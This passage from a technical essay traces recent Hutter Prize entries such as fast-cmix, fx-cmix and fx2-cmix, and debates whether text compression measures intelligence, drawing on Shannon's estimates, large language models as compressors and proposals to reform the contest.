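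Kumar made that design faster. Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* describes him as a quantitative developer at a New York trading firm. His archive is within 0.04% of cmix-hp's in size, so anyone who could compute it in time could have achieved almost all of the 1.04% improvement he was paid for two years earlier. Fast-cmix's speed advantage depends on the machine. It took 34 hours on Bowery's desktop but 53 hours on Mahoney's laptop, no faster than cmix-hp, with the processor idle for 12% of the run.

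Some followers of the contest objected that this was "mere" optimization. Bowery (2023), in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, answered with the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that good research ideas can look like failures when they don't suit the hardware of the day. Bowery thought that work on general-purpose processors might lead to better hardware. That is a generous view of work that made an existing algorithm run faster on an existing chip. A simpler defence is that the contest has a time limit, so the next entrant can use any time saved to run more models.

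### Markup, then words

Orav used the time for a new central model. In fx-cmix, he replaced the one inherited from Rhatushnyak's paq8hp series with his own, fxcm, which parses the page as it reads. It tracks whether the next character falls inside a link, table, template, list, quotation or pair of brackets, and changes its contexts to match. In a table, for instance, the column matters more than the previous word. Cilibrasi had tried a small part of this in 2006 with his bracket model.

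Orav also compared the two models on their own, with the same preprocessing. An early version of fxcm compressed enwik9 to 126.2 MB and the old model to 130.6 MB, a difference of 3.3%, and fxcm was 30% faster. But the full fx-cmix, which also had a new dictionary, improved on fast-cmix by only 1.38%, because the other models in the mixture already compensated for some of the old model's weaknesses.

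For fx2-cmix, Orav and Knoll first reduced the computation by removing 13 predictors and three mixers, and by skipping a weight correction when the error is small. This let them add more language processing. The dictionary step replaces words with short codes, and earlier programs gave their models only those codes. fx2-cmix decodes them as it runs so that its contexts can use the actual text. A stemmer strips endings, which lets "river" and "rivers" share a context, and sorts some words into types such as articles, conjunctions and prepositions.

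The program then keeps four histories of recent words, each up to 256 words long. The first holds every word in its coded form, and the second holds every decoded word in the current sentence. The third covers the current paragraph and leaves out words such as "the" and "and". The fourth also leaves out prepositions and some adverbs. It reduces both "the capital of the province" and "a capital in a province" to "capital province", so what the program learns from one phrase applies to the other.

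To reorder the articles, they reduced each article's embedding to a single number and sorted by it. They then grouped neighbouring articles into clusters and restored the original order within each cluster. They moved image and disambiguation pages to the end by hand. Together, these steps gained 1.59%.

### The 2026 entries

In 2026, Ibrahim Marcouch released cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix, and a modified version of cmix-lex appeared as *cmix-obias*. Neither was on the prize page's list of winners at the end of June. According to its description, the cmix-obias archive restored enwik9 exactly, but no total size is given, so it is unclear whether it was small enough to win.

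Its design again uses gains in speed to do more modeling. Fifteen optimizations make it 76% faster without skipping any corrections, which leaves time for a larger LSTM with 256 cells. PPMd's predictions also feed directly into the LSTM's output.

The newer idea is a small network, trained beforehand, that corrects the forecasts. Its weights take up 23,002 bytes, or about 11,500 numbers at two bytes each, which is tiny by the standards of modern language models. If both the compressor and the archive contain the weights, the network has to save about 46,000 bytes, or 0.04% of the current record, just to offset their size. The program tufazip, by He, runs outside the prize's limits and starts from 4.33 MB of pretrained weights, which would add 8.66 MB to a prize entry if both files contained them.

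### Language, format and engineering

Kumar's award was for engineering. Orav's first award owed a good deal to format, since most of the contexts he added follow Wikipedia's markup, though better tables and a new dictionary also helped. Margaritov's reordering of articles uses their subject matter, which is closer to meaning than to markup, but much of the benefit comes from repeated words and phrases. The fx2-cmix award is the hardest to divide among these causes. Its description reports large improvements from the new word types but gives no separate figures for the word types, the article order and the markup changes.

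Mahoney's benchmark offers a rough check on the total. The PAQ version paq8px has no models specific to Wikipedia, does not preprocess the file and leaves the articles in their original order. With 28 GB of memory and an LSTM, it compresses enwik9 to 125.1 MB. fx2-cmix produces an archive 12% smaller using a third of the memory. The gap comes partly from better modelling of English, but it also includes everything that Rhatushnyak and his successors fitted to this file.

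In 2006 Mahoney expected this of the early entries. He thought tuning would soon stop helping and that later gains would have to come from syntax and meaning. As an example of what a program could learn from plain text, he noted that about 0.8% of lines in enwik8 contain "color", but about 14% of lines with "blue" do. A program that remembers "blue" can therefore encode "color" in fewer bits, without anyone telling it that blue is a color.

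Fraser (2026), a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, is less hopeful. In his talk *The Hutter Prize*, he argues that deeper understanding, such as a grasp of how a discourse is organised, makes a model more complex without saving enough bits to make up for it. He also says it is unclear whether the winners are learning syntax, meaning or "just formatting". The word histories in fx2-cmix are evidence that some grammar does save enough bits at this scale, but the grammar is simple, and Orav and Knoll wrote the word types into the program themselves.

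## How to judge what a smaller file says about intelligence

Fraser's doubt concerns the contest's central claim. Hutter and Mahoney hold that statistical tricks stop helping at some point, and that a program can then shrink the file further only by using the knowledge a reader has. Mahoney calls modelling natural language "AI-hard", meaning that solving it would also solve speech recognition, translation and the reading of scanned text. A speech recogniser, for example, has to rate "recognize speech" as more likely than "reckon eyes peach". In his view, compressing text perfectly would be as great an achievement as passing the Turing test.

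The Hutter Prize's FAQ makes the case with a short passage about HTML and XML, two markup languages, from which Hutter has removed twelve words. Simple string matching fills some of the gaps. "HTML" and "XML" stand before "documents" in the first sentence, so they probably belong before "documents" in the last. Other gaps require grammar, such as "can be ___ by a series of characters", which needs a participle like "represented". The gap in "there are ___ types" can be filled by counting the two types listed after it. The first missing word is "SGML", an older markup language, which only someone who knows the field would guess. Hutter concludes that a program that restores text as well as a person does should count as having the same understanding. He ends with a sentence stripped of most of its vowels, saying roughly that you can do a lot without understanding, but more with it.

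A compressor reads in one direction, so it reads "two" before the list. Counting still saves bits, because a program that has read "two" can predict that the list will end after the second item. But we can't tell from the passage how many bits such understanding would save across the whole file. If understanding raises a word's probability from 1/8 to 1/2, it saves 2 bits, and string matching may already allow many words to be encoded in only a few bits.

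Zip programs also compress files, but nobody credits them with understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) responds that every compressor is sensitive to some kind of structure, which may be in the world or only in how people record it. The paper concludes that compression alone does not show what a system understands, and recommends looking at what the system can predict as a result.

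### The human yardstick

Hutter's FAQ says that a program that compresses enwik9 better than a human should be smarter. The usual figure for how well humans compress text comes from Claude Shannon, who in 1951 had a reader guess a text letter by letter and counted the guesses each letter took. An identical twin who made the same guesses could recover the text from the counts alone, so the counts encode the text.

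The guess counts show the order in which the reader ranks the letters, but not how sure the reader is. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess the other 20%. If the reader is always 80% sure of the first guess, each letter carries an average of 0.72 bits. If the reader is certain of 60% of the letters and gives two candidates even odds for the rest, the counts are the same but the average is only 0.4 bits. Shannon could therefore give only a range, which was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for readers who had seen the preceding 100 letters.

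*fx2-cmix* uses 0.89 bits per character, which is within Shannon's range for English, yet it cannot hold a conversation. This does not by itself refute a link between compression and intelligence, because the two figures come from different texts. Shannon used a biography of Thomas Jefferson, reduced to 26 letters and the space. The Wikipedia file has capitals, digits and punctuation, which make it harder to predict, but about a quarter of it is markup, much of which is easy to predict. If the markup took no bits, *fx2-cmix* would be using 1.18 bits for each remaining character, still within Shannon's range. The program can also draw on hundreds of megabytes of the same encyclopedia, while Shannon's reader had 100 letters of context and a lifetime's knowledge of English.

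The range is too wide to serve as a threshold for this file. Mahoney's benchmark includes bsc-m03, a program that rearranges text to group characters with similar surroundings. It has no rules of grammar, yet it compresses enwik9 to 1.28 bits per character in under three minutes.

A defender of the contest can point out that the lower end of the range is still about a third below the current record. Mahoney's argument also concerns an ideal compressor, and does not imply that a program with a near-human average has near-human abilities. A program may predict templates and phrases that last appeared 400 MB earlier better than people do, but do worse than them wherever prediction depends on meaning.

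The file also does not consist of conversation. Legg and Hutter, in their 2007 survey of intelligence tests, tied compression to the Turing test through a large corpus of dialogue, in which a good predictor would identify likely replies. Anyone can generate text with a compressor by sampling each next symbol from its predictions. But *Language Modeling Is Compression* warns that a good compression rate does not guarantee good text, because each small error becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

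### One file and its format

Winning entrants have fitted their word lists and markup rules to Wikipedia, so a record may reflect knowledge of one file. Hutter answers that such tuning will not bring the major gains, which he expects from programs that learn the rules of language from the text itself. Such programs would compress other texts well too. He also considers enwik9 comparable in size to the non-visual knowledge of an average adult, so he sees tailoring a program to that file as tailoring the program to human performance.

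A model can compress Wikipedia well without having a general ability to find patterns, as an experiment in *Language Modeling Is Compression* shows. The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on enwik8. One with 3.2 million parameters, or learned weights, then compressed enwik9 to 17% of its size, about half the size of gzip's output. But it more than doubled the size of photographs. Chinchilla, a far larger model trained on text from many sources, compressed the same photographs to less than half their size and beat the image format PNG. Photographs are a harsh test for a text compressor, though, and Hutter's claim is about other text.

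*ts_zip*, by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, compresses text using a ready-made language model with 169 million parameters, trained mostly on English. It compresses enwik9 to 1.08 bits per character, not counting the model. *fx2-cmix* does better with everything counted, although it has to learn most of its English from the file. A ranking on enwik9 therefore puts a specialized program with handwritten rules for Wikipedia above a model with broader training. On *Alice in Wonderland*, *ts_zip* needs 1.14 bits per character, while the best program in Mahoney's 1999 test needed 1.86 on a simplified version. However, the novel is free online, so the model may have been trained on it.

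### Predicting and acting

Hutter defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a compressor has no goals. His survey with Legg records the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. It also notes that a young child knows a great deal about dealing with the world, but little of this knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

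In reply, Hutter points to decision theory, which AIXI uses to turn predictions into actions. In practice, though, planning is a separate hard problem. Hutter also rejects the objection that words mean nothing without sight and touch. He argues that novels describe many physical scenes, and that the relations between words in a large enough body of text reveal their meaning.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* proves that compression and prediction are equivalent for compressors that preserve order, meaning that texts in alphabetical order have codes in the same order. For other compressors, the equivalence can fail if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a file might contain the output of such a function followed by the input. A compressor can store the input alone and recompute the output,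 but a predictor reading from the left reaches the output first and cannot work out the input from it, so it predicts neither. The prize's winning programs avoid this problem because they are built around a predictor and use arithmetic coding, which preserves order.

### Large language models as compressors

In 1999 Mahoney found it comforting that "compression, like AI, is still unsolved". In *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*, Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas (2026) find it peculiar that many people now think AI is much closer to being solved than compression is. If AI and compression are the same problem, they should have advanced together. But the contest's rules exclude the large language models that changed people's minds about AI.

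*Language Modeling Is Compression*, which Hutter co-wrote in 2023, measured what the size rule does to them. The figures are percentages of enwik9's original size:

| Compressor | Archive alone | Archive plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

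At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 GB, or 140 times the size of the file. Without the weights, the compressed file would be 83 MB, well below the prize record. The researchers cut the file into pieces of 2,048 bytes, which put Chinchilla at a disadvantage because it could not use earlier articles. However, its training data included Wikipedia, so some of its success may come from memorization.

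Newer models compress text well even when they are unlikely to have seen it. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, tested the Qwen3 models on a megabyte of news articles published about a year after the models' release. The standard compressor zstd used 2.47 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 600 million parameters, used 0.80, and one with 14 billion used 0.60. Including the weights in the compressed size raised the smallest model's figure to 4,801 bits per byte. Greene estimates that this model would have to compress about 2.88 GB of similar text to overtake zstd. Results also depend heavily on the choice of text. The 14-billion-parameter model used 1.87 bits per byte on the idiosyncratic language of James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, about three times as many as on the news.

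In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress text better also do better at other tasks. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each and giving every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. Benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area.

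This is strong support for a link between compression and ability, but in a different setting from the prize. Huang and colleagues did not count the size of the weights, used fresh text instead of a fixed file, and compared only well-trained language models with one another. Their result does not imply that a program like *fx2-cmix* would reason any better if its total size fell by another 1%. They also concentrated on models straight from pre-training, because further training to answer questions can make a model a better assistant but worse at predicting, and therefore compressing, arbitrary text. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) raises a narrower objection, that earlier work treated code as a branch of natural language although code has strict syntax and explicit abstractions.

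### A contest on future text

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) that counting the model's size in the total has made the prize irrelevant. He praises the rule for preventing memorisation, but argues that modern AI improves through huge models and training sets, and a 1 GB file is too small for such models to save more space than they take up. For example, a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text would have to compress 800 TB, or 800,000 files the size of enwik9, to offset its extra 8 trillion bits. He adds that twenty years of the contest have had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI.

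Branwen would let entrants train on anything before submitting frozen programs. The organisers would then run these on fixed hardware, perhaps monthly, to predict the changes people had made to Wikipedia since the programs were submitted. This would reward some knowledge of the world, such as which facts are likely to go out of date. Each entrant would also receive the current champion's forecasts alongside the text. Copying them would match the champion's score, so any improvement would reflect information that the champion's forecasts lacked.

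Hutter's FAQ suggests getting around the size rule by letting a large network learn online, that is, while it compresses the file, as the winning programs' mixing weights already do. The entry then needs to contain only the network's structure, its learning procedure and a fixed seed for its random starting weights. Greene describes the total size as the area under the training curve plus a short program. The network's poor early predictions increase this total, but Hutter does not consider this a drawback in a fair comparison. Online learning answers Branwen's point about large networks but not about pre-trained ones, since a network that starts from nothing cannot use what other models learn from text outside the file.

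Branwen's argument is stronger on contamination. Hutter distrusts test sets because they can leak or already be in the training data, and neither can happen to text that nobody has written yet. But Branwen's proposal would probably require organisers to filter out vandalism and edit wars, which involves judgements that the prize avoids by requiring an exact copy of one file.

Hutter's and Branwen's hardware rules are harder to reconcile. Hutter bans GPUs partly to keep spending from deciding the contest, while Branwen would allow them within a fixed budget for each test run, which would not limit what entrants spent on training beforehand. Hutter concedes that huge Transformers have achieved the best code lengths on enwik9 through online learning, but says they are too slow for the contest. The hardware limits therefore hinder large networks that learn from scratch, and the size rule hinders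 pre-trained ones.

### The same file without the limits

The Large Text Compression Benchmark drops the prize's hardware limits but still counts the decompressor's size. On 25 March 2026, Mahoney's table had nncp in first place at 107,261,318 bytes, the full cmix second at 108,244,767, and *fx2-cmix* third at 110,351,665. Nncp, also by Bellard, trains a Transformer as it compresses, and took about 67 hours. Branwen cites an earlier version, which beat cmix with 56 million parameters and a single GPU, as a hint of what happens when the constraints relax. But by March, unrestricted hardware had gained only 2.8% over *fx2-cmix*, probably because any outside knowledge stored in the decompressor still adds to the total size.

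On 7 September, He took second place with tufazip, at 105,388,353 bytes. Its Transformer has 163 million parameters, which would take up more space than the entire entry even at one byte each. Because the network learns as it processes the file on two GPUs, the entry stores only a 4.33 MB starting model, which has 34 million parameters at about one bit each. The program copies this model's two pre-trained layers into twelve, which then learn separately.

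The leader in September was fx2-cmix-transformer, at about 97 MB according to Hurwitz and colleagues. That is 0.78 bits per character, and 12% less than fx2-cmix. Downing reported that by 21 November a dozen hybrid compressors could beat tufazip, which would put tufazip around thirteenth. None of the dozen relies on a neural network alone.

The hybrids' lead suggests that exact recall of earlier text still saves bits that a network of this size does not. Such recall helps in a file full of repeated templates and phrases, but Hutter did not mean his missing-words passage to illustrate it. He calls compression on one file "a limited measure of intelligence", and his program does not use such hybrids.
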